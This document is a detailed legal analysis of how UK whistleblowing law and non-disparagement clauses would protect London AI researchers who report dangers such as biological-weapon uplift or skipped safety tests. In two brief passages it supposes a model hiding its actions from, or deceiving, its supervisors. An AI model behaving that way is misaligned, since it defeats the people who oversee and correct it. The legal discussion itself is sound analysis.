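Section 43B(3) does not specify whether it also covers foreign offences. Section 43B(2) expressly mentions foreign law, which suggests that Parliament would have done so in 43B(3) if it had wanted to include foreign offences. A company could reply that "an offence" has no geographical limit. The question could matter to a London researcher who revealed classified American information.

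Section 43B(4) contains a narrower exclusion for legal advice. If Google's managers ask an in-house lawyer whether a release is lawful, the lawyer cannot make a qualifying disclosure of what the managers said in confidence.

The examples below apply these rules to five disclosures a London researcher might want to make. They cover only whether each disclosure qualifies, not whether the recipient is permitted.

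### Example 1: a model that helps with a biological weapon

A researcher tests a model that the company plans to release next month. The model gives accurate help with a step in making a biological weapon, a step that most people without training would fail at. The researcher reports the result.

This disclosure probably qualifies. The test result is specific enough to satisfy *Kilraine*, the relevant category is danger to health or safety, and the public interest is obvious. The company's best argument would be that an attack is improbable even with the model's help, so *Kraus* excludes the disclosure. The researcher can reply that the release is probable and would itself endanger people. This argument is stronger after release, when the researcher can say that the model is already endangering people and doesn't have to rely on the word "likely".

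The company might also say it planned to add a filter that blocks such answers. The researcher's belief could still be reasonable if she did not know about the filter. If she did know, she would need a reason to think it would fail, such as a test in which users got around it.

She should describe the result without publishing the model's instructions. Publishing them could be an offence under terrorism law, in which case section 43B(3) would remove her protection. It would also spread the danger she was trying to prevent.

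### Example 2: a departure from the safety framework

A company promises in its published safety framework to run a certain test before each major release. An employee learns that managers skipped the test to meet a deadline.

A safety framework is a company's own policy, so breaching it does not automatically break the law. If only British law counted, an employee who reported a skipped test would probably have to show that skipping it endangered people. That might be difficult, because an untested model can still be safe.

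California's SB 53 makes the case much easier, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Under section 43B(2), a breach of that duty counts in Britain even though the duty arises under foreign law. The employee should identify the promise in the framework, say what the managers did instead, and mention SB 53. The disclosure could still qualify if SB 53 turned out not to cover this model, provided the employee reasonably believed it did.

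The disclosure therefore probably qualifies. But if the framework's wording is only that the company "may" run the test, or if managers are allowed to substitute another one, the employee may have no reasonable basis for believing that the company breached the framework. A disclosure about a trivial lapse, such as publishing a report two days late, might also fail the public interest requirement.

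### Example 3: a forecast that AI will cause catastrophe

A researcher tells a journalist that AI in general will probably cause a catastrophe within ten years and that the whole industry should slow down.

This researcher has less trouble with *Kraus* than a colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because someone who sincerely puts it at 60% believes that it is "likely" even in the strictest sense. The forecast most likely still does not qualify, because the worker must disclose information. It is an opinion about the future of a technology and has no more factual content than the hospital worker's general accusation.

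The result could change if the researcher gave the evidence behind the forecast. Suppose unpublished experiments at the company show its current model hiding its actions from the people who supervise it, and the company is about to let the model run important computer systems. Those facts could tend to show a danger to health or safety, and the researcher could disclose them even while being wrong about the catastrophe. A tribunal would consider whether the experiments support a belief in that particular danger, without having to decide whether AI will destroy civilisation.

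A researcher who makes only the general forecast may not need the 1996 Act's protection, because a statement about the whole industry might not count as criticism of Google. The more the researcher blames Google in particular, the more likely the non-disparagement clause is to apply, but blaming it without giving facts does not help bring the statement within section 43B.

### Example 4: the terms of a foreign military contract

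An employee reveals the terms of a contract to supply AI to a foreign military because she thinks the public should know about it.

The terms of Google's contract with the Pentagon probably do not qualify on their own, although they are information and many people would think that publishing them was in the public interest. Section 43B also requires the information to tend to show one of the matters it lists, and unethical business is not among them. A term permitting "any lawful government purpose", as this contract has, is not on its face evidence of a crime.

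The employee would have a better case with evidence of how the military uses the technology. If internal messages suggested that the military was using it to select targets without regard to civilians, she might reasonably believe that the messages tended to show war crimes. It would not matter that the crimes happened abroad. She could also rely on the danger category, which covers "any individual" and makes no exception for lawful dangers. Read literally, it could apply to almost any weapon. A tribunal might be reluctant to read it that broadly, and the company could point out that a broad contract for AI services might be used mainly for paperwork.

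An employee who discloses classified material may lose protection under section 43B(3), which excludes disclosures that are a crime to make. This risk is more obvious where the contract involves British defence information, because the Official Secrets Act may apply. For a purely American contract, protection may depend on whether the exclusion covers foreign crimes.

In May, Foxglove announced a claim over Google's work for Israel, and the case may show how a tribunal approaches such concerns. The union supporters Steinhorn interviewed, however, want staff to be able to withdraw their work from technology that may enable governments to kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Section 43B would not protect this, because refusing to work on a project is not a disclosure of information.

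### Example 5: a misleading statement to a regulator

A company tells a regulator that its model passed every safety test, but an employee has seen the results and knows that it failed two.

This is the strongest of the five cases. The employee can compare the company's statement with the test results, which is very specific information. Misleading a regulator often breaches a legal obligation and may be a crime. For example, it is an offence in the UK to knowingly make a false statement in response to a formal information notice from the data protection regulator. If the failed tests revealed a danger to health or safety, hiding them could also count as deliberate concealment.

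The company might reply that the tests were out of date, or that the regulator had asked about a different version of the model. Neither explanation would defeat the disclosure if the employee had no reason to know of it. But an employee who had only heard that "we lied to the regulator", and could not say what the lie was, would be in the same position as Kilraine.

The case is harder if the company was voluntarily answering questions from a public body that had no power to require truthful answers. British law may then impose no duty to answer accurately. The employee could still rely on SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, but only if the failed tests concerned a catastrophic risk.

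## Whom staff may tell: the company, a regulator, an MP or the press

Sections 43C to 43H of the 1996 Act set out who may receive a qualifying disclosure and on what conditions. The conditions are easiest to meet when a worker tells her employer or a lawyer. To tell a regulator, she needs more confidence that the information is true, and to tell the press she also needs a good reason for going public. If a researcher showed the same test result to her manager and to a newspaper, the Act might protect only the disclosure to her manager.

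The Act does not make workers start with the employer. A researcher who meets the conditions for a regulator can go there first.

### The employer

A worker who makes a qualifying disclosure to her employer under section 43C does not have to prove anything further. She may doubt the allegation, as long as she reasonably believes that the information tends to show a danger or one of the other matters in section 43B. She is also protected if her managers already knew the information, because under the Act, drawing their attention to it counts as disclosing it.

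It is less clear who counts as the employer. A line manager or human resources officer normally does, but a colleague of the same rank might not, because they do not receive reports on the company's behalf. This could matter in the claim Foxglove announced in May, which concerns emails and leaflets to colleagues.

The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google is concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads much of the work, has moved there, and Demis Hassabis has shifted to a strategic role as chairman. A London researcher employed by a British company may therefore want to warn a manager who works for an American one.

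Section 43C of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* lets a worker report to someone other than her employer in two ways. If she reasonably believes that a failure is mainly somebody else's conduct, or that somebody else is legally responsible for it, she may report it to them. She could therefore tell Google's American company if she reasonably believed it had breached California's SB 53. And if her employer has authorised a procedure for reporting to another person, such as a hotline run by head office or an outside contractor, a report made through it counts as a report to the employer.

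### Google's internal channels

Google refers its staff to reporting channels, but little about them is public. Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in 2025. Without one, outsiders cannot tell who receives a report, how soon the recipient must answer, or whether the procedure authorises staff to approach anyone outside the company.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving its AI responsibility team, of roughly 90 people, out of DeepMind in early September. The team was to join the global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy. According to the Russian technology site iXBT.com, the team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. A researcher with an alarming result about biological weapons might well take it to this team.

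DIGITIMES also reported worries inside Google, voiced before the move, that it could make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. A team that sits beside lobbyists may come under pressure to treat a safety problem as a public relations problem, but it may also be freer to object to a release than a team that answers to the people building the model.

The move probably doesn't affect whether a report to the team is protected. It could matter if the researcher later goes to the press, because a tribunal would then consider what Google did, or could reasonably have been expected to do, about her first report.

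### A lawyer

Section 43D of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects any qualifying disclosure that a worker makes "in the course of obtaining legal advice". The worker does not have to believe the allegation is true. This makes a lawyer a good first choice for a researcher who is unsure whether her information qualifies, or whether her contract has an exception for whistleblowing.

Section 43D protects a disclosure only if the worker makes it while seeking legal advice. Sending documents to a barrister friend in the hope that he will publicise them would not count. For London staff considering a union, the union's solicitor can give legal advice, but a conversation with an organiser about campaign tactics probably falls outside the section.

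Section 43E lets workers report to a government minister only if ministers appoint their employer or members of the body that employs them, so it does not cover Google's staff.

### Regulators and MPs

Section 43F covers disclosures to prescribed persons, which are regulators and other bodies that the government has named as recipients. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the subjects listed for that body and that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.

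Suppose a model gives dangerous answers in one test, and the researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a bug in the test explains them. She can tell her manager. She would have trouble telling a regulator that the model is dangerous, because she thinks it probably isn't. But she could truthfully report that one test gave this result and that nobody has yet ruled out a bug. Stating her doubts makes the truth condition easier to meet, though if she has too many, the information may no longer tend to show a danger.

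*The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014) lists the prescribed persons and their subjects. These entries from the Order, as it stood in April 2026, are the most relevant to AI:

| Recipient | Subjects, in brief | An AI concern that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Data protection and freedom of information law | A company trains a model on medical records unlawfully |
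| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Safety of workers and the public, in the industries and activities HSE polices | A factory robot ignores its stop command |
| Local authorities that enforce health and safety law | Matters that may affect the safety of workers, or of the public because of people's work | An office-based company prepares to release a dangerous model |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023, among others | An AI search tool leads users to illegal material |
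| Competition and Markets Authority | Sales and services that harm consumers, and competition | A company misleads customers about a model's reliability |
| Secretary of State for Health and Social Care | Protecting the public in England from disease and other dangers to health | A model helps people make a pathogen |
| Secretary of State for Business and Trade | Company fraud and misconduct, consumer safety | A company sells an unsafe AI toy |
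| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality and human rights law | A recruitment model discriminates by race |
| Members of the House of Commons | Any matter the Order lists for another recipient | Any of the above |

HSE is probably the wrong body for Google DeepMind staff to warn about a risk to public safety from an advanced AI model. The better recipient may be the council department that inspects local shops and restaurants. HSE's *Enforcement allocation* explains that local authorities are the main enforcers of health and safety law in offices, and *The Health and Safety (Enforcing Authority) Regulations 1998* (1998) include "office activities" among the work that local authorities police.

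The government's online guide to the list, *Whistleblowing*, makes this mistake easy to make. It lists public safety as a separate subject for HSE, whereas the Order limits HSE's subjects to activities that HSE polices. It also tells workers that they "must make sure" they have chosen the correct body, although the Act requires only a reasonable belief that they have. A researcher who went to HSE because of the guide would have a good argument that her belief was reasonable.

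The council's entry is broad, covering matters that "may affect" the public's health and safety because of what people do at work. Read literally, that includes a model its developers might lose control of. Google could argue that the entry is about ordinary workplace safety law, since it applies only to councils that enforce that law. But the literal reading is still reasonable, and section 43F requires no more than that.

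The guide says workers can blow the whistle to their MP, but it doesn't say that the subject must appear somewhere in the Order. If the council's entry covers dangerous AI models, a researcher can also take the same concern to an MP, who is better placed to question ministers about it. The Order doesn't require the MP to represent the researcher's constituency, and it doesn't list members of the House of Lords.

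A breach of SB 53 is harder to report to a regulator, because no British regulator's remit covers that law. An employee who learned that managers had skipped a promised safety test would have to report this as a danger to the public, or perhaps as company misconduct.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its scientists would understand a result about biological weapons much better than a council inspector would. But neither the April 2026 version of the Order nor the November 2025 guide lists the institute or any other body with general responsibility for AI.

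Ministers later amended the Order on 28 April, with effect from 2 June, according to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026). The update history of *Whistleblowing* mentions new prescribed persons and changed subjects, but does not name them. One addition is the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms. Winson's *SRA designated as “prescribed person” under Public Interest Disclosure Act* reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority was also added recently. Neither has a general AI remit. A researcher who wants to rely on section 43F should check the amended list before reporting.

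Ministers usually choose bodies that oversee a sector, often as its regulator, according to the government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*. The institute has no power to stop a release, so its absence from the Order fits that pattern. The pattern is not a strict rule, because the Order also includes the NSPCC, a children's charity.

If ministers added the AI Security Institute to the list, they would also have to choose which subjects staff could report to it. The Security Industry Authority (SIA), for example, is listed only for its work on private security. It will soon take on duties under Martyn's Law, which requires venues to prepare for terrorist attacks, and the government plans to extend its prescribed status to cover them when the law takes effect, probably in spring 2027 (SIA, 2026). If the institute were listed only for biological and cyber risks, a researcher worried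 about a model that deceives its supervisors might still be unable to use this route. The same choice would arise if ministers listed an AI regulator, as campaigners propose.

Unless the June amendment added the institute, a report to it has to meet the same tests as a report to a newspaper, though the researcher could much more easily show that choosing the institute was reasonable. Google could remove the difficulty without any change in the law by naming the institute in its whistleblowing procedure, because reports to the institute would then count as reports to the employer.

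Researchers can also get round the problem by telling an MP about a danger that falls within the Order and asking the MP to pass the information to the institute. The MP could be the technology secretary, if that minister sits in the Commons, because the Order does not exclude ministers.

### The press and social media

Section 43G covers disclosures to anybody else, including a journalist, a campaign group or the followers of a social media account. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* sets four conditions:

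1. The worker reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
2. The worker is not making the disclosure for personal gain.
3. At least one of three "gateway" conditions applies.
4. It is reasonable to make the disclosure in all the circumstances.

The first condition is the same as for a regulator, but it is harder to meet in practice because a headline may turn "one test failed" into "Google's AI is unsafe". The tribunal should judge what the researcher told the journalist, not the headline, so she would be wise to make the disclosure in writing and keep a copy.

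The second condition would exclude a researcher who sold her story, or who bet on a fall in Alphabet's share price before publishing. An unpaid interview causes no such problem. A researcher who was planning to write a book might be harder to judge, because she could want both to warn people and to sell copies.

The gateway conditions are:

- The worker reasonably believes that the employer will subject her to a detriment if she tells the employer or a prescribed person.
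- No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that the employer is likely to conceal or destroy evidence if she reports it internally.
- She has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

The first gateway requires the worker to fear punishment for telling Google or a regulator. Google's non-disparagement clause is weak evidence for that fear, because it mainly threatens people who criticise the company in public. Google's statements that it encourages internal discussion would also count against her. Evidence of how managers had treated colleagues who raised similar concerns would help her more.

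A researcher can use the second gateway, fear of a cover-up, only when nobody on the list covers the matter. If a tribunal reads the council's entry broadly, she can report more AI risks to a council or an MP, but she can take fewer straight to the press on that ground.

The third gateway is the simplest for most researchers. An email to a manager about the concern is enough, and the researcher's later disclosure can include what the company did or failed to do in response. The Act sets no waiting period between the two.

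She must still satisfy the fourth condition. The tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing or likely to happen again, and whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to somebody else. That duty could come from a promise Google made to a customer, such as the Pentagon, but Google's own wish for secrecy is not a listed factor. If she reported the failure earlier, the tribunal also considers the response and whether she followed any authorised internal procedure.

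Section 43G does not exclude social media, but a public post is harder to justify when one regulator or specialist journalist could have used the information. A post also reaches rivals and criminals, and the researcher cannot take it back.

Employment tribunals have protected disclosures to the press. In 2001, one found in favour of Kay, who managed a hospital ward for elderly patients. He had complained internally about a shortage of beds and been told there was no money. When the shortage got worse, he wrote a satirical letter to his local newspaper, and the hospital trust gave him a final written warning. The tribunal thought it reasonable for him to go public, partly because he had no reason to expect another internal complaint to achieve anything. Other tribunals do not have to follow this decision, but it shows that a satirical letter can be protected.

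Mrs Street, the worker in the best-known appeal on external disclosure, lost her case. She was an administrator at the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre from 1989 until 2001. Thompsons' *Blowing the whistle* reports that she accused her manager, Mr Hampton, of fraud, including setting up a secret account. She took her allegations to Chesterfield Borough Council, according to Personnel Today's *This week’s case round-up*. She refused to cooperate with an independent investigation, which cleared him, and the centre dismissed her.

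The tribunal accepted that Street believed her allegations and was not seeking personal gain. It still rejected her claim, because section 43G then required good faith and she had acted out of personal hostility towards Hampton. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2004. According to the summary of *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers’ Centre*, the court held that a worker lacked good faith if her predominant motive was something other than the public interest.

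Street could not lose on that ground today, because bad faith now only reduces compensation. A tribunal would still have to consider the gateways and whether it was reasonable to approach the council. An employer might argue that motive is one of "all the circumstances", but accepting this would defeat the purpose of the 2013 change. A London researcher who is angry with Google would still be wise to keep her anger out of the disclosure.

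Workers cannot be sure in advance that a tribunal will find an external disclosure reasonable. In *ALM Medical Services v Bladon* (2002), a care-home company dismissed a nurse who took his concerns about patients to outside inspectors. He won at the tribunal, but the Court of Appeal sent the case back. Personnel Today's *ALM Medical Services v Bladon* explains that the tribunal should have heard witnesses on issues including whether the external disclosure was reasonable. A researcher who gives an interview might therefore not learn whether it was protected until a full hearing much later.

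### Exceptionally serious failures

Section 43H removes the gateways when the failure is "exceptionally serious". The worker can be protected even if she has told no one else and does not fear punishment. She must still reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure is reasonable, which depends particularly on who receives it.

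The Act doesn't define "exceptionally serious". The government's *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* leaves the question to tribunals and courts, case by case. Section 43H also requires that the failure actually be exceptionally serious, so a worker's reasonable belief that it is isn't enough. A researcher who sincerely but wrongly thinks a problem is catastrophic could therefore lose her protection, even though the same mistake wouldn't have affected it if she had told her manager instead.

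The seriousness of an AI risk could be judged by the possible harm or by its probability. A 1% chance that a model contributes to a million deaths is exceptionally serious by the first measure, but a company could argue that it is not serious by the second. Judging by the possible harm seems more sensible, since most people would call it exceptionally serious if an airline knowingly flew a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. A tribunal might still want strong evidence for the 1%, and researchers often disagree about such numbers.

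### The biological-weapon result, recipient by recipient

The researcher in the earlier example found in her tests that a model due for release next month gives accurate help with making a biological weapon. Her information is assumed here to qualify under section 43B.

She can tell her manager or the AI responsibility team immediately, even if she suspects a flaw in the test. She can also show the result to a lawyer who is advising her.

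If she is confident in the result, she can go to a prescribed person. The health secretary's entry fits best, because it covers protecting the public in England from disease. *Whistleblowing* allows workers to report directly to the UK Health Security Agency, which does much of this work. The local council and an MP are reasonable alternatives. Ofcom fits less well, unless the problem concerns a service that the Online Safety Act regulates. She can make any of these reports without telling Google first.

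If she wants to tell the AI Security Institute herself, she probably needs section 43G or 43H. If she had already reported the risk to her manager, she could use the third gateway in section 43G. She should then find it easy to show that the disclosure is reasonable, because the institute has relevant experts and good reason to keep the details secret. She could rely on section 43H without having told anyone first if the tribunal agreed that releasing the model would be exceptionally serious.

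Telling a newspaper is riskier. Suppose she tells her manager on Monday, and by Friday the company has postponed the release and begun work on a fix. A tribunal could easily find it unreasonable for her to give an interview on Saturday. Her case would be far stronger if the managers had told her to delete the result and kept the release date. Even if she feared a cover-up, she could not use the second gateway, because she could report to the health secretary instead.

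Posting the result on social media has all the disadvantages of telling the newspaper, and there is no editor to remove dangerous details. She might still be able to justify it if everyone else had ignored her and the release was hours away.

### The EU AI Office and the US Securities and Exchange Commission

Some foreign regulators have more power over Google's AI than any British body. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can act if Alphabet misleads its investors. The Order lists neither, so a London researcher who reports to either must satisfy section 43G or 43H unless Google's own procedure authorises the report.

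A report to the AI Office should often be protected. If Google had ignored an internal report about a breach of the AI Act, the researcher would meet one of the conditions for disclosing it outside the company, and telling the regulator that enforces the Act would be reasonable. A tribunal might be less sympathetic if she had gone to the AI Office first, when Google could have fixed the problem in a day. She would probably have to rely on British law, because EU whistleblower protection works through the national laws of member states.

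The SEC can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A researcher who reports to the SEC hoping for such an award may be acting for personal gain, which would defeat her claim under both sections. The 1996 Act ignores rewards payable under "any enactment", but this probably means British legislation, since the Act mentions foreign law in section 43B(2) but not here.

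She could avoid the problem by reporting without seeking an award. If she did seek one, American law might not protect her job. A US appeals court ruled in 2014 that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not protect a Siemens employee who had worked in China, and a researcher employed in London would face the same objection.

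## How much of the non-disparagement clause a court would enforce

Section 43J of the 1996 Act, printed in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), voids a term between worker and employer only "in so far as" it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google's non-disparagement clause is therefore void to that extent, and the rest of it stands.

Criticism that is not a protected disclosure falls under the ordinary law of contract, confidence and free expression, which is much less certain. A former employee who criticised Google in this way would have several good arguments, and Google would probably struggle to win much money from her. But she could not be sure of winning, and Google might be able to stop her from repeating the criticism.

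### What section 43J removes

Section 43J applies to a ban on criticism because its text covers "any provision", even though its heading mentions only duties of confidentiality. It also covers agreements other than the employment contract, so a researcher who promises silence in return for a payment when she leaves can still make a protected disclosure. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that a disclosure made after the job ends can be protected.

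An agreement with another company in the group may be harder to challenge. Technology companies often pay staff partly in the parent company's shares, under a separate contract. If that contract banned criticism, the parent could argue that it was never the worker's employer, so section 43J does not apply.

Google's exact wording is not public, so here is an invented clause:

> The Employee shall not, during the employment or at any time after it ends, make any statement that criticises or disparages the Company.

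Suppose a researcher who signed this clause has left the company. The table shows how section 43J would affect five things she might do.

| What she does | Whether the clause still applies |
|---|---|
| Tells the health secretary that a model gave accurate help with a biological weapon in a test | No |
| Tells a newspaper the same thing after her managers ignored her | No, if going to the newspaper was reasonable |
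| Posts the same thing online without having told anybody else | Probably, unless the failure is exceptionally serious and posting was reasonable |
| Says in an interview that Google disgusts her | Yes |
| Writes that Google should not sell AI to armies, relying only on news reports | Probably |

The first three rows concern the same fact and differ only in the recipient and the circumstances. *43J*, a guide by the whistleblowing charity Protect, calls the section "not a magic bullet" because protection depends on what the concern is and who hears it.

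The last two rows are odder, because a researcher may have a statutory right to reveal a frightening unpublished result but has no such right to give an opinion that reveals nothing. Parliament wrote the section to stop employers from hiding wrongdoing and danger, and an opinion about published news doesn't uncover either.

An interview will usually mix both kinds of statement. If she describes the test result and then calls the executives cowards, section 43J could protect the description but not the insult. Google could in theory sue over the insult alone, but it would have to explain to a judge why one insult in an interview about biological weapons justified a lawsuit.

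### Harassment, discrimination and crime

Parliament has restricted silencing terms on a few other subjects. The broadest restriction is section 202A, which the 2025 Act adds to the 1996 Act. It will void a term so far as it stops a worker making an allegation about certain harassment or discrimination at work, or about how the employer responded. Unlike section 43J, it sets no conditions about who hears the allegation, so a worker could go straight to a newspaper. The UK government's press release *Victims of workplace abuse will no longer be silenced* includes non-disparagement clauses among the NDAs the government is targeting.

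Section 202A does not yet protect anyone, because ministers have brought into force only the powers to write regulations under it. Those regulations will define the "excepted agreements" that can still require silence. The reported start dates differ. Crossland Solicitors, in a briefing also called *Employment Rights Act 2025*, gives September 2027. Jones (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson*, that NDA reforms would take effect in January, but may have meant a different measure. Whichever date is right, section 202A will cover only agreements that people sign after it starts, so it will not affect Google's old contracts.

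Section 202A could matter to a future recruit, since the discrimination it covers includes treating someone worse because of a protected belief. The engineer whose case Foxglove announced in May alleges discrimination of this kind. Someone who signed a contract after section 202A came into force could make such an allegation in public, whatever the contract said, but could not rely on the section to criticise the military work itself.

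People who report sexual harassment already have some protection, because the report can be a qualifying disclosure. *The Employment Rights Act*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, notes that such a report will override a confidentiality clause. The worker still has to make the report to a permitted recipient.

Under section 17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, an NDA cannot stop victims or direct witnesses of a crime, or people who reasonably believe they are one or the other, from reporting it to the police, helping a regulator with it, or getting confidential advice or support from certain bodies. The section does not free them to tell the press. The UK government's factsheet *Non-Disclosure Agreements* explains that section 17 applies to agreements made on or after 1 October 2025. It therefore does not cover the original contract of a Google DeepMind researcher who joined in 2023,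 though she could still report the crime as a whistleblower.

Neither section is aimed at AI risk, and the UK government says the new rules will not affect legitimate uses of NDAs, such as protecting commercially sensitive information.

### The warning to solicitors

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, first issued a warning notice on NDAs in 2018. In it, the regulator tells solicitors not to use an agreement to prevent or deter someone from making a protected disclosure, reporting a crime or reporting misconduct to a regulator, and not to propose clauses they know are unenforceable.

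The notice applies to the solicitors who draft and enforce contracts, including in-house solicitors, but does not change the contracts themselves. A solicitor who ignores it risks disciplinary action. A solicitor could probably defend a non-disparagement clause that clearly exempted protected disclosures, but would find it harder to defend a letter telling a former researcher that she may never say anything critical to anyone, because the solicitor would know that this is false.

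So the notice may affect what Google's solicitors are willing to write in a threatening letter, but it gives the researcher no defence if Google sues.

### Whether a ban on criticism restrains trade

English courts refuse to enforce a term that unreasonably restricts a person's freedom to work. Under this rule, called restraint of trade, an employer must show that the term protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets or customer relationships, and goes no further than necessary. Courts often enforce a six-month noncompete clause but would almost certainly refuse to enforce a lifelong one.

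The rule against restraint of trade may not apply to a ban on criticism. Google could argue that the clause restricts what a researcher can say but not where she can work, since she could still join OpenAI.

Some AI researchers, though, need to criticise AI companies to do their jobs. Suppose a former DeepMind researcher joins a non-profit that tests models and publishes the results. If Gemini does badly, she has to keep quiet or leave her name off the report, so the non-profit might find it simpler to hire somebody else. The same could happen to a researcher who wants to become a journalist or advise a parliamentary committee.

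Courts have sometimes taken a broad view of what counts as trade. In *Proactive Sports Management v Rooney* (2011), the Court of Appeal applied the rule against restraint of trade to an eight-year contract over the use of the footballer Wayne Rooney's image. The contract restricted how he could earn money from his image, though he remained free to play football.

In a much older case, *Neville v Dominion of Canada News* (1915), a newspaper that informed its readers about land investments in Canada had promised, in a deal over money it owed, not to comment on a particular land company. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the promise because it would have stopped the paper from warning readers even about a fraud. A former researcher could make a similar argument about a clause that stops her from warning people about a dangerous model. Google would reply that a newspaper exists to inform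 its readers and an engineer does not. That distinction is a poor one if she now evaluates AI systems for a living, though it is fair if she has moved to unrelated engineering work.

If the rule does apply, Google would have trouble defending a clause with no end date. An employer has some legitimate interest in protecting its reputation, and criticism from a former insider can do more damage than a stranger's. But it is hard to see why that interest should last 40 years, or cover true statements about products that did not exist when the employee left.

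A court judges reasonableness at the date of the contract, so Google's decision to drop the lifetime extension for new recruits does not prove that the extension was unreasonable in 2023. The decision would still be awkward for Google, which would have to explain why it once needed a protection it now does without.

A researcher who won this argument might still be bound by part of the clause. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that a court may delete the unreasonable words from a restraint and enforce the rest, as long as what remains makes sense and the deletion does not greatly change the overall effect. In the invented clause, a court could delete "or at any time after it ends" and keep the ban for current staff. It could not add a two-year limit to make the clause enforceable.

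### Confidential information after leaving

If a former employee reveals something that is not public, Google could rely on its confidentiality clause or on the implied duty of confidence. That would strengthen its position, though how much depends on what she reveals.

The leading case on the implied duty of confidentiality is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler managed sales for a company that sold fresh chickens from vans. He left to start a competing business, taking his knowledge of the company's customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal held that an employee must keep a wide range of information confidential while employed, but that after the employee leaves, the implied duty covers only trade secrets and similarly sensitive information. The company lost because Fowler's knowledge was not sensitive enough.

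By analogy, the method for training Gemini would be a trade secret, but a manager's rude remark about the safety team at a meeting would not. Many things researchers want to disclose fall in between. A failed safety test, for example, might show competitors something about how a model works, or it might only embarrass the company.

Fowler's contract had no confidentiality clause covering the period after he left, and an express clause can probably protect more than the implied duty does. The Court of Appeal suggested in *Faccenda* that even an express clause could not protect information below the level of a trade secret, but later judges have doubted this. A Google researcher therefore cannot safely rely on *Faccenda* to publish everything short of a trade secret.

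An employee may have a defence if publication is in the public interest. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), a former sales manager at a laundry company had given the Daily Mail information suggesting that laundries were secretly agreeing to keep prices up. The company argued that his defence was too weak to go to trial. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because courts will not enforce a duty of confidence to hide misconduct that the public ought to know about.

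*Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984) extended the defence to cases without misconduct. Lion made a device that British police used to measure drivers' breath alcohol. Two former Lion technicians gave the press internal documents that cast doubt on the device's accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed the Daily Express to publish because an inaccurate reading could have helped to convict an innocent driver, even though Lion had not necessarily done anything wrong.

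The facts of *Lion* resemble a warning about AI quite closely. In both cases, a technical employee knows that a product the public relies on may be unreliable, the manufacturer wants to keep the evidence private, and nobody has clearly broken the law. The comparison is weaker if the model has not been released, since no one relies on it yet, or if the employee could have gone to a regulator. The judges recognised that the press is not always the right recipient for information that the public has an interest in. Instructions for a weapon would be an extreme example.

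Courts now decide the public interest defence by weighing disclosure against confidentiality. In a 2006 case about Prince Charles's private travel journals, the Court of Appeal said a judge should ask whether it is in the public interest to break the duty of confidence. It isn't enough that the information is interesting or even important. A promise freely made in a contract counts in favour of secrecy, so a researcher who signed a confidentiality clause has a slightly weaker defence than one who didn't.

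Trade secrets law has its own exception for whistleblowers. A 2016 EU directive requires courts to reject a claim against someone who revealed a trade secret to expose "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Britain implemented the directive in 2018, before leaving the EU, but relied largely on the existing law of confidence for this exception. A British researcher would therefore probably argue *Lion* first. It may also serve her better, because a model can be dangerous even if no one has committed misconduct.

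All these defences developed for people who reveal secrets. It would be strange if a former employee could lawfully publish a confidential test report but owe damages for saying that Google tests its models badly, without revealing anything. A court could avoid that result by refusing, on grounds of public policy, to enforce the non-disparagement clause against speech the public has a strong interest in hearing. *Neville* supports this approach, but it is not settled law.

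### Article 10 and lawful conduct

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. It binds governments and courts, so a researcher cannot sue Google directly for breaching it. But the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to act compatibly with the Convention, and a judge who orders a researcher to stop speaking restricts the researcher's expression, no matter who requested the order.

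The European Court of Human Rights considered the disclosure of a private company's secrets in *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist several multinational companies' tax returns and related documents. These helped to show how the companies reduced their taxes, which was not necessarily illegal. Luxembourg's courts convicted Halet and fined him €1,000, and the European court ruled that this breached Article 10.

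The court considered whether Halet had other channels, whether the information was authentic, whether he acted in good faith, whether the public interest in the information outweighed the harm from disclosing it, and how severe the penalty was. It accepted that the public interest can extend beyond illegal acts to lawful conduct that is open to criticism, and to information that contributes to a serious public debate.

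*Halet* thus covers a wider range of disclosures than section 43B. The terms of a military AI contract might not tend to show a crime or a danger, but they could easily contribute to a public debate. British courts must take the judgment into account and may use it when they weigh the public interest in a confidence case, but they can't use it to add an eighth category to section 43B.

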